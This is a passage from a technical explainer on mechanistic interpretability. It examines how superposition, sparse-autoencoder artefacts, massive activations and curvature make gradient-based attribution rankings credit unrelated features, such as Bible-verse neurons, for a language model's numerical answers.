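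A regular pattern shows which inputs activate the feature, but not that the model uses it. The Anthropic researchers suspect that some of their less important features with roughly periodic patterns are by-products of how the model represents numbers. An intervention with a specific predicted result can settle whether the model uses the feature. Replacing it with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" should change the model's answer to 36 + 29 from 65 to 68. The replacement should have no such effect on 37 + 28, which has the same sum but doesn't activate the original feature.

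The label should be tested separately, by changing the volume number and the kind of text. A feature that represents citations should be active on most of them, whatever the volume number, while one that does arithmetic should be inactive when the volume is 37 and active in a table unrelated to journals.

An equivalent grid for the Bible-verse neurons would vary the two numbers after the "9" and present each pair as decimals, verses, dates and software versions. If the neurons' activations depended on which number is larger in all four settings, their label would be hiding a general comparison, but if they were active whenever "11" appeared, they would be responding to that token.

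## How do superposition and feature dictionaries mix unrelated concepts into a number's score?

A feature can have an accurate label and still get a high score on a number it has nothing to do with. The score depends on the angle between the feature's direction and the number's direction, and in a model that stores more features than it has dimensions, those angles are rarely exactly 90 degrees. Sparse dictionaries add further errors because there are many ways to divide one activation vector among features.

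### High scores by chance

Suppose a feature with activation a writes along a direction d of length 1, so that it adds the vector a × d to the residual stream. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the residual stream, which is the direction in which a small change raises the output fastest. A small increase in a then raises the output at a rate of d · g, and gradient times activation becomes

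score = a (d · g)

Nothing in this formula depends on what the feature means. Every active feature gets a score unless d and g are exactly perpendicular.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. In m dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the dot product typically has a size of about 1/64, or 0.016. If g also has length 1, an unrelated feature with an activation of 20 typically contributes a score of about 20/64 ≈ 0.31, which can be positive or negative.

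This is a small score, but a ranking picks out the scores furthest from zero. Among 10,000 such features, the largest score will be about four standard deviations from zero, or 4 × 0.31 ≈ 1.25. A feature that really favours the right number, with an overlap of 0.1 and an activation of 10, scores only 1.0. About 14 of the unrelated features would have larger scores, so the relevant one would probably be missing from the top ten.

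The example assumes that 10,000 unrelated features are equally active and that their directions are random. That number is too high for a single text position, where a sparse autoencoder may have only 64 active features. Among 64 features, the largest chance score would be about 0.8, and the relevant feature would rank first about nine times out of ten. But 64 features in each of 32 layers at five positions add up to 10,240, so a ranking over a whole prompt needs a correction for the number of features compared.

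### Why real features are not random directions

The second assumption is also wrong. If 64 unrelated features each added about 0.31 with a random sign, their sum would typically have a magnitude of about 0.31 × √64 ≈ 2.5, more than twice the contribution of the relevant feature. A model with that much noise would make many mistakes, so training should reduce the overlaps that do the most harm.

In 2022, Anthropic researchers built a toy model of superposition. As Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, it compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

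h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a set of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If two features overlap by 0.1 and b is −0.2, activating one at a value of 1 gives the other 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero, so the overlap causes no error. But if three active features each overlap with a fourth by 0.1, the fourth gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and appears to be present when it isn't. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

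Training can't remove the overlaps altogether. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a modified version of the toy model and give a lower limit. Among n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. For 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0135, barely below the random value of 0.0156. An ideal arrangement would make all the overlaps about this size. It would hardly change the typical score, but would eliminate the extreme ones, and the largest chance score in the example would fall from 1.25 to 0.27. Whether unrelated features reach the top of a ranking therefore depends mostly on how many unusually large overlaps a model has.

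Language models seem to have more large overlaps between vectors than chance would produce. *LLaCO* (2026) measured the similarity between input token vectors in eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Between 0.09% and 5.2% of pairs, depending on the model, had an absolute cosine above 0.1. Among random directions in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one pair in a billion would exceed that. For output vectors, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between tokens falls roughly in proportion to 1/m in four model families, where m is the number of dimensions. Random directions would follow the same pattern. Both results concern tokens rather than features, but they suggest that most overlaps are about as small as chance predicts and a minority are much larger.

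The large overlaps often link related things. *Representational Capacity* (2026) attributes the strongest similarities between token vectors to shared spelling or meaning, and treats incidental similarity as interference that the model tolerates. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how such overlaps can be useful. They trained a network like the toy model to record which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of text. When they compressed the words into few dimensions or penalised large weights, words that tend to occur together got overlapping directions. The presence of "December" then helped the network recover "Christmas", and this inference is usually right because the two words often appear together.

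The same process could make features with unrelated labels overlap with numbers more than they would by chance. The September 11 attacks, Bible verses and prices all appear next to numbers in ordinary text. An overlap between a feature for the attacks and the direction for "11" would improve predictions in news articles but interfere when the model compares decimals. This is an inference from a small network trained on word lists, and none of these studies tested it on numbers in a language model.

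Overlaps that come from the data should also recur in newly trained models. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained toy models ten times in each setting and compared which features overlapped. The correlation between runs was 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were independent, but 0.80 to 0.92 when all inputs were correlated.

### Interference in a trained language model

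Olah and colleagues treat two parts of a model as connected when what one part writes overlaps with what the other reads. They call the connection an interference weight if it makes the model's predictions worse or doesn't improve them. They trained a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both versions, while the interference weights in one version were independent of those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interfering connections had similar sizes, so discarding the small ones would not separate them. They describe these results as very preliminary.

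*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then demonstrated an interference weight in a language model trained on real text. The model has one layer, 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Since this connection runs directly from an input token to an output token, it can't be an artefact of a feature dictionary.

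In the same prediction, the direct path contributed most to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". The model correctly predicted "E" because it was the one continuation that all three paths scored fairly highly. Examining only the top token from each path would have turned up three irrelevant tokens and missed this overlap.

The connection to "utions" was large but had almost no effect on the output. Turner and colleagues estimate the effect of a connection of strength w on a token's logit as

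½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the token's probability. If p is close to zero, even a strong push makes little difference. For example, adding 1 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.0001% to about 0.0003%, or from 40% to 64%. By this measure, the connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times weaker than the strongest connections from "IN", and the connection to "E" rose to second place.

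Numerical answers may be more exposed to interference. When a model has to choose between 9.8 and 9.11, "8" and "11" both have substantial probabilities, so a small unintended push towards one of them can change the answer. The same push towards an unlikely token such as "utions" would have no visible effect.

However, most of the influential connections were helpful. In each of the six types of connection that Turner and colleagues examined, the most effective helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 0.01 nats. These results are evidence against interference dominating rankings in general, at least when the rankings measure effects on probabilities. But the effects were averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens, and a single connection typically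 helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so one that is useful overall could still push towards the wrong number on a particular prompt.

### Number tokens share part of their direction

The output vectors of rival number tokens tend to be similar, which creates another source of high scores. Suppose the output vectors for "8" and "11" are

- "8" = (3, 1)
- "11" = (3, −1)

The first coordinate favours numbers in general, and the second distinguishes the two. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.8. Suppose a verse feature writes (2, 0), because a book of the Bible is usually followed by a number, and a decimal feature writes (0, 1), because 9.8 is larger than 9.11.

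| Feature | Score on "8" | Score on "11" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible verses | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Decimal comparison | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The verse feature scores six times as much as the decimal feature on the logit of "8" alone, but zero on the difference between the logits of "8" and "11". Its score of 6 is still a real contribution, because the feature makes "8" more likely than a word such as "the". This helps explain why the model produces a number, but not why it produces 8 rather than 11. A neuron about gravity could get a high score on "11" in the same way.

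Part of a score can be shared by every token in the vocabulary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) reports that the cosines between input token vectors are mostly positive in almost all the models it surveys. If output vectors also share a direction, a feature that writes along it raises every logit. As *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so a single logit can rise without any change in behaviour. That paper subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses a logit difference when there is a natural competing token.

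Using the logarithm of a token's probability also removes much of the shared part, because its gradient subtracts the average of all the output vectors, weighted by probability. If "8" has a probability of 40% and "11" has 60%, the verse feature scores 6 − 6 = 0 on the log-probability of "8", and the decimal feature scores 1 − (0.4 − 0.6) = 1.2. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their attribution to the same output token, once using the logit and once using the log-probability, and found a rank correlation of only 0.57. It scored prompt tokens, so the figure for internal features could be different.

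There is direct evidence that number tokens have similar output vectors. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) reports that 36 of the 40 tokens closest to a digit were other number tokens. When a model learned a preference for "seven" from another model's outputs, the logits of "eight", "nine" and "six" were among those that rose most. Across all other tokens, the rise in logit had a rank correlation of 0.44 with similarity to "seven". *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small transformer trained on sudoku. Output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.2 if their tokens shared a row and a digit, 0.37 if they also shared a box, and about zero if they were unrelated. Whether similar output vectors let an unrelated concept change a number is a separate question, covered later.

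Some researchers remove the shared part before studying numbers. In their letter-counting experiments, Datta and colleagues subtracted the average logit of the two leading wrong answers from that of the right one, so that an equal rise in all three would not count. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the average of the ten digits' output vectors in Gemma4-12B-it, which leaves nine dimensions that distinguish one digit from another. None of these studies measured how much of an unrelated feature's score comes from the shared part. Ranking the same features twice, once by a single number's logit and once by a logit difference, would be an easy way to find out.

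A logit difference cancels only what the two chosen tokens share, so a feature can still overlap by chance with the direction that separates them. It also covers only one step of the answer. Juan and colleagues found 13 directions that carry the number but barely affect the digit the model is about to write. When they took pairs of numbers with the same first digit and swapped the number along those directions, the second digit changed to the intended one in 77.6% of cases. A feature that acts along these directions would have a low score on the first digit and still affect the second.

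### How a dictionary can move a score to the wrong feature

The overlaps so far have been between vectors that the model itself uses. A sparse autoencoder adds another step by dividing the residual stream h into the features' vectors, a constant b and an error e, the part it fails to reconstruct. Multiplying each part by g divides the total contribution, g · h, into the features' scores plus terms for b and e. The model determines this total, but a different dictionary can divide it differently without any change in what the model does.

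A feature dictionary can mix concepts through feature absorption, in which a specialised feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model represents "number" along a direction n and "scripture" along a perpendicular direction v, both of length 1. A verse reference has both properties, so its activation is n + v. The dictionary can represent this with separate features for n and v, each with activation 1, or with a single verse feature that has direction (n + v)/√2 and activation √2, while the number feature stays inactive.

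Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second needs one active feature instead of two, and its activations sum to 1.41 instead of 2. Training for sparsity therefore favours it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves a similar result for any pair of features in which one occurs only when the other does. Now suppose n has an overlap of 0.5 with the output gradient and v has none:

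| Dictionary | Score of number feature | Score of verse feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Absorbed feature | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model does the same thing in both rows, and the verse label correctly describes when the feature is active, but the second row makes scripture appear to contribute to the number. This effect can explain a high score only if the verse feature is active on the prompt. It would naturally explain why a verse feature scores highly on a real verse reference, but for 9.8 and 9.11 one would also have to explain why the feature is active on decimals.

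A related problem is feature splitting, in which a dictionary has several narrow features in place of a broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no feature for punctuation, and notes that larger dictionaries split more. A "number" feature might split into features for numbers in dates, prices and verse references. A general contribution could then appear under an oddly specific name on any one prompt. If several narrow features are active at once, they also divide the score among them. Four features with scores of 0.5 each would all rank below an unrelated feature with 0.8, although together they contribute 2.0.

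The reconstruction error e can completely hide a contribution. If the information that separates 8 from 11 is mostly in e, no feature gets the score for it, and the list of top features fills with features whose small scores are due to chance. The size of the error is easy to underestimate. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variation in the model's activations. Nearly all of this variation was along one direction, and the dictionary missed 33% of the rest. A list of top features is therefore much more informative if it includes the error term's score.

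### Massive activations and unstable rankings

The dominant direction in Qwen comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few text positions, often the first. They attract attention to those positions, and their values can be mostly independent of the text. In the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variation in middle-layer activations.

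A dictionary can reconstruct this direction in many ways, and some of them produce large scores from nothing. Call the direction v, and let u be any perpendicular direction of length 1. Two features with directions

- d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u
- d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

and activations of 100 add up to exactly 100v, because their u parts cancel. Suppose v has no overlap with the output gradient and u has an overlap of 0.1. The scores are then +8.7 and −8.7. Both features would be near the top of a ranking, even though together they contribute nothing and the model's activation has no component along u. Another training run could choose a different u and produce two different features.

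Delisle and Tan tested this by training several dictionaries for each model with different random seeds. They counted two features from different dictionaries as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero. In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. In four other models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match.

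They then repeated the ranking using gradient times activation, summing the absolute scores over many tokens. The table shows the percentage of features that had a match in another run. For the dictionaries in the last column, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction.

| Model | All features | Top 50 by ablation | Top 50 by gradient times activation | Same ranking after the repair |
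|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 17.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 45.5% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 16.0% | 46.5% |

The repair works very well for the first three models, but the Gemma models are harder to explain. Their top features were stable when ranked by ablation but much less so when ranked by gradient times activation, and in Gemma-2-9B fewer than half had a match even after the repair. Something other than the dominant direction must affect the gradient scores there, possibly errors in the gradient estimate, which the next section covers.

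Retraining isn't always necessary. Delisle and Tan also kept the original dictionaries and left out features whose directions partly aligned with the dominant one. This removed only 0.7 to 3.9% of features, and 77.5 to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. For Llama-3.1-8B, ignoring the first text position may be enough, since the dominant direction's share of the variation then falls from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that share is still 99.7% without the first position.

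The features that rank highest after the aligned ones are left out are also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and changed their activations to make the model switch between "is" and "are". With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With the aligned features left out, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases respectively. These success rates are still low, so a feature that recurs in every run doesn't necessarily control the behaviour being studied.

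Less prominent features are unstable too. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier study in which only about 30% of features appeared in both of two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B. Another study they cite found that groups of features largely cover the same space even when the individual features differ. After Delisle and Tan's repair, 44 to 68% of all features had a match. Adding up the scores of a group of similar features is therefore often safer than interpreting each one.

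### Which of these effects change the output?

Interference between the model's own directions changes its output whether or not anyone trains a dictionary. If a neuron writes a vector that happens to raise the score for "11", the model becomes more likely to answer "11". Absorption, splitting and cancelling pairs in the dictionary change only which features the answer is attributed to, not the answer itself.

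Ablation doesn't reliably separate the two. Setting a dictionary feature to zero subtracts its vector from the residual stream, which changes the output even if the feature is an artefact. In the cancelling pair, removing d₁ leaves 50v − 87u, so the residual stream contains a large component along u that the model never produced. Delisle and Tan found evidence of this in four models, where removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. The features with the largest measured effects can therefore be the least meaningful.

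Comparing dictionaries is more informative. If a verse feature has a high score in one dictionary but the score moves to a number feature in another, the first result was probably due to absorption. Large scores of opposite sign that nearly cancel also suggest an artefact. A score that recurs across dictionaries is better evidence of a real influence, but not proof, because training for sparsity favours absorption in all of them.

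These dictionary faults cannot explain the Bible-verse result, because Transluce ranked and removed neurons, which are part of the model itself. Interference could still explain it. The verse neurons may push towards "11" because verses and numbers occur together in the training data, or because their directions happen to overlap. Repeating the experiment in separately trained models would help to distinguish these explanations. If the overlap comes from the data, verse neurons in those models should usually push towards the wrong answer too, but if it is accidental, they should push towards the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

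## When does gradient times activation give the wrong score?

Interference and feature dictionaries can put an unrelated feature high in a ranking even when the scores are accurate, but the scores can also be wrong. Gradient times activation takes the slope of the output at a unit's current activation and assumes the slope stays the same down to zero. If the slope changes, a unit that hardly affects a number can get a high score, and a unit that the answer depends on can get a score near zero.

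### A straight line in place of a curve

Let z(a) be the output when the unit's activation is a. A Taylor expansion of the effect of removing the unit gives

z(a) − z(0) = a z′(a) − ½ a² z″(a) + …

where z′ is the slope and z″ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The first term is gradient times activation. The score omits the second term and everything after it.

Suppose the output is max(0, a − 2), where a is the unit's activation. The output stays at zero until a passes 2, then rises with slope 1. At a = 2.1, the score is 2.1 × 1 = 2.1. But removing the unit by setting a to 0 only lowers the output from 0.1 to 0, so the score is 21 times too large.

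The opposite error occurs when the output has levelled off. The function tanh(a) rises steeply near zero and flattens out just below 1. At a = 3 its slope is about 0.01, so the score is about 0.03, but removing the unit lowers the output from 0.995 to 0. The first unit would score about 70 times as much as this one, although its true effect is a tenth as large.

Adding the second-order term would not correct either score. The first function is straight on both sides of its kink, so its curvature at 2.1 is zero and the term adds nothing. For tanh, the term raises the score from 0.03 to 0.12, still far below 0.995. A Taylor expansion is accurate for small changes, but setting a unit to zero is often a large change.

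### Where the curves are in a language model

The softmax in attention levels off in the same way as tanh. Each head gives every earlier position a raw score, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head has two positions to attend to, and one feature gives the correct position a lead of 6. The weight on that position is then 0.9975, and its slope with respect to the lead is only 0.0025. Gradient times activation gives the feature a score of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Without the feature, the head would split its attention evenly, and the weight would fall by almost 0.5. A feature that makes a head attend to the right number in a sum could therefore be essential and still be missing from the list.

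Gradient times activation has the same problem when the output is a log-probability. Suppose a model chooses between "8" and "11", and one feature accounts for the whole logit difference of 6, which gives "8" a probability of 99.75%. The feature again scores 0.015, although removing it would lower the log-probability by 0.69. When the output is the logit difference, the feature correctly scores 6. Both outputs remove what the rival number tokens have in common, but the logit difference doesn't level off when the model is confident.

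Normalisation is another curve. Before each block reads the residual stream, the model divides it by its overall size. As a simplified case, let a unit contribute a to one coordinate, let everything else contribute 1 to another, and let the next layer read

a / √(a² + 1)

At a = 3, the reading is 0.95 and the score is 0.09, because a larger a also increases the divisor. At a = 0.1, the reading and the score are both about 0.1. So normalisation badly distorts the scores of units that make up much of the residual stream, such as those behind massive activations, but hardly affects the scores of other units.

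In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without normalisation, but this did not make attribution patching significantly more accurate. Attribution patching is the version of the score that multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between two prompts.

Scores are also unreliable when a unit affects the output along several paths that nearly cancel, because a small error on one path can change the sign of the total. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the answer's logit directly and subtracts 4.8 through later layers, for a true effect of +0.2. If the gradient overestimates the second path by 10%, the score is 5 − 5.28 = −0.28, and the neuron appears to hurt the answer when it slightly helps.

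### Most of the error arises after the unit

*When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that correcting a neuron's score with the curvature of its own activation function makes the score less accurate. That curvature is easy to calculate, but the error depends on how all the later layers respond to the change. The paper compared gradient estimates with actual patching in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The curvature of the whole network after the neuron was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%.

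When an activation changes by a vector δ, the second-order term is ½ δᵀHδ, where H contains the second derivatives of the output. H is far too large to write out, but calculating the product Hδ takes only one extra backward pass. The paper adds this term to the ordinary estimate. It also tests a version that divides the change into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

The table shows some of the paper's results. Errors are averaged over the five components (mainly attention heads) with the largest true effects on each prompt, and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to pick the right name to complete a sentence. In greater-than, the only task about numbers, it has to produce a two-digit number larger than an earlier one.

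| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well in Llama on names and numbers, but in Pythia-410M the activations change so much that a single correction overshoots. On factual questions in Llama, even five steps leave an error of almost 49%. The paper's most striking result, a fall from 7.4% to 0.6% on the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, deserves little weight because, according to a note to the same table, the task is incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers into separate tokens.

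This way of measuring error also gives limited information about unrelated features. The paper selects components by their true effects, so it mostly tests whether the gradient misses important components. Finding out how often the gradient exaggerates unimportant ones would require measuring the error for the components with the highest scores.

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. The paper defines a reliability score,

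|½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |gradient estimate|

which is close to zero if the omitted curvature is small and close to 1 if it is as large as the estimate. For the tanh example it is 3, a clear warning. For max(0, a − 2) it is zero, even though the attribution is 21 times too large, since there is no curvature at the current activation. Sparse dictionaries often have kinks of this kind, so a low reliability score is less reassuring for dictionary features than for attention heads.

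In Pythia-410M, a reliability score threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms. The score is therefore more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for deciding which to discard. One GPT-2 head that responds to repeated words ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it to 12th.

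The correction lowered the error by 56 to 67% for neuron values taken before the activation function, but by only 2 to 7% for values taken after it, which are the ones Transluce's Monitor scores. The paper attributes the smaller reduction to the rest of the network being nearly linear in the value after activation. If so, plain gradient scores for these neurons should already be fairly accurate. But the reduction would also be small if most of the remaining error came from third-order and higher terms.

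### Averaging the slope or freezing the curves

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one activation with its average over many activations. For a single unit, multiplying a by the average slope between 0 and a gives exactly z(a) − z(0), because adding up the slope along the way recovers the total change. In practice, one takes the slope at a limited number of evenly spaced points. For the two earlier examples, this gives:

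| Method | max(0, a − 2) at 2.1 | tanh(a) at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2.1 | 0.03 |
| Average slope over 5 points | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Average slope over 10 points | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| True effect | 0.1 | 0.995 |

Both estimates improve steadily, but with ten points the first is still twice the true effect.

Integrated gradients have little point when applied to one unit at a time, because setting the unit to zero and measuring the result takes less compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* estimates that scoring the heads of an 8-billion-parameter model separately takes about 25 days of GPU time per task. Researchers therefore usually change all the units together, for example by gradually blending one prompt's input vectors into another's, and take the gradient for every unit at each step. With ten steps, scoring the whole model takes ten backward passes. But the scores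 now divide up the total change between the prompts, so a unit's score may not equal the effect of removing that unit alone.

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats three parts of the model as constants when it calculates the gradient: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and one factor of the activation function. In Llama, the activation function is x · σ(x), where σ(x) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The slope of x · σ(x) is zero at x = −1.28, so gradient times activation is zero, although the neuron's value is −0.28. Treating σ(x) as constant gives a score of x · σ(x) = −0.28, which is exactly the contribution lost by removing x. Treating the divisor as constant also gives the right score in the normalisation example.

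RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values, as Llama does in every MLP neuron. If an earlier unit with activation a feeds both values, their product is proportional to a², so gradient times activation gives twice the true effect and halving corrects it. But if the unit feeds only one of the values, the unhalved score is already right, and halving makes it too small.

Arora and colleagues at Transluce used RelP in their 2026 work on neuron circuits. Earlier researchers had concluded that neuron circuits needed to be much larger than circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference came from the choice of unit. Circuits made from the MLP's hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than those made from the coordinates of its output, though still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP removed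 the remaining difference and took one backward pass instead of ten. Using hidden neurons and RelP together, they found the roughly 200 neurons that were enough for verb agreement.

This is an advantage for studying unrelated features, because neurons are part of the model and can't be artefacts of a dictionary. But the tests were about grammar rather than arithmetic. RelP also ignores a unit's influence on the attention weights, so a feature that only helps an attention head find the right number would get no credit.

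### Is the score worse on arithmetic?

The best evidence on arithmetic comes from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author. It compares attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using four grammar tasks and the addition, months, weekdays and hours tasks of Feucht and colleagues. Each test uses a pair of prompts with different answers. The researchers keep the highest-ranked components as they were on the first prompt and replace all the others with their activations on the second. They then measure the remaining logit difference as a fraction of the intact model's on the first prompt, and average this over different numbers of components kept. The result can be above 1 because the remaining difference can be larger than the original.

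For attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the results were:

| Task | Gradient at one point | Integrated gradients | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four grammar tasks | 1.10 to 1.26 | 1.10 to 1.27 | 0.21 to 0.23 |
| Addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.17 |
| Months | 0.14 | 1.08 | 0.18 |
| Weekdays | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Hours | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

Ranking components by the gradient scored 0.14 on all four arithmetic tasks, slightly worse than ordering them randomly. The paper gives a score of about 0.25 for random orders, but that is for its main benchmark. A score of 0.14 is probably the minimum, which a ranking gets if performance doesn't recover until almost every component is restored.

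The gradient fails badly here, but the units are very large. An MLP block contains 14,336 neurons, and swapping all of them is a much bigger change than removing one. When the researchers ranked individual neurons instead, the gradient scored 1.00 to 1.60 on the arithmetic tasks and integrated gradients scored 0.99 to 1.41. For SAE features, the gradient was only a little behind integrated gradients on average.

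But that measure gives most weight to large sets of components, and users of a tool like Monitor look only at the top of the list. The paper's other measure, compactness, gives more weight to small sets and counts how often the model still prefers the right answer. The table shows averages over the four tasks of each kind. Random orders scored 0.02 to 0.04.

| Units ranked | Tasks | Gradient at one point | Integrated gradients |
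|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Grammar | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Neurons | Grammar | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Neurons | Arithmetic | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| SAE features | Grammar | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| SAE features | Arithmetic | 0.33 | 0.50 |

For neurons and SAE features, gradient times activation does far better than chance on arithmetic, but it trails integrated gradients by more than it does on grammar. The neurons that matter for a sum are probably on its ranked list, but below some less important ones.

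It is unclear why arithmetic is harder. *Matryoshka Attribution* finds that the weak gradient methods differ from its own method mainly on MLP blocks and match it on attention heads. The same gradient method also scored only 0.25 on the names task in three of four models, and 0.32 in Llama, so the failure is not unique to numbers. Curvature is probably part of the explanation. On the main benchmark's addition and subtraction tasks, integrated gradients scored 0.48 and 0.39 with five steps but 1.22 and 1.23 with ten, so the slope must change a lot between the two prompts.

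Representing numbers on circles could produce this kind of curvature. Suppose a later component's response to the last digit d varies as cos(2πd/10). The curve is flat at d = 0, so the gradient there predicts no change if the other prompt has d = 5, but the response falls from 1 to −1. The grammar tasks may avoid this problem because the model only has to distinguish singular from plural. This explanation is a conjecture, and the poor results on names suggest that it is incomplete.

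Part of the gap may also come from the implementation. The same benchmark includes another version of attribution patching, which should be nearly the same calculation as the gradient method. It scored 0.95 on addition and 0.94 on subtraction, while the gradient method scored 0.26 and 0.30. The difference might come from details such as which prompt is used to compute the gradient, or whether the ranking ignores the sign of the scores. Until someone varies these details one at a time, the figure of 0.14 is weak evidence that gradients in general fail on arithmetic.

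RelP did not do well here either, scoring 0.35 on addition and 0.36 on subtraction. Its average over all the tasks was lower than that of integrated gradients, although Arora and colleagues at Transluce had earlier reported that RelP was the best method on this benchmark. A related method that gives components credit for changing the attention weights scored about 1.2 on both arithmetic tasks, but simply restoring the ordinary gradient through those weights did not improve RelP. These results are for heads and blocks, so they don't contradict RelP's success with neurons on grammar.

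A method can score well on a benchmark without finding the right neurons. Feucht and colleagues had already identified the neurons in layer 18 that perform the addition, so a method's choices can be checked against them directly. Several methods in *Matryoshka Attribution* use training to learn which neurons to keep. They restored much more of the logit difference than integrated gradients did, but some of them found the known addition neurons no more often than chance. Apparently, a set of neurons can push the model strongly towards the right answer without including the ones that normally calculate it.

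### What an attribution graph holds fixed

Attribution graphs avoid some of these errors by freezing the attention weights and normalisation divisors. Each feature's effect on the input to another is then exactly linear, so the gradient stays constant. However, the graph describes a model in which the frozen parts never respond to an intervention. It also includes only the features that are active on the original prompt, and assuming that the others don't matter is much riskier than it sounds.

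Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK dictionaries, which give every feature an encoder score, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 3.00, 2.00 and 1.95. Removing a feature in the previous layer raises the third score by 0.10, to 2.05. The second feature's activation then drops from 2.00 to zero, and the third feature's jumps from zero to 2.05. The attribution graph predicts no change in either, because the second feature's score hasn't moved and the third feature wasn't in the graph.

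Such changes were common in Li's tests of five public pairs of dictionaries for the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Each pair covers two neighbouring layers, and each dictionary has 32,768 features and keeps 16 or 32 of them at each position. In 74 to 89% of cases, setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next layer's dictionary selected. On average, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations.

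Li then built a corrected graph, which predicts the new encoder score of every feature and selects the top k again. Error is the size of the mistake divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1. For the main Pythia-70M pair, the median error was 0.739 for the ordinary graph and 0.121 for the corrected one.

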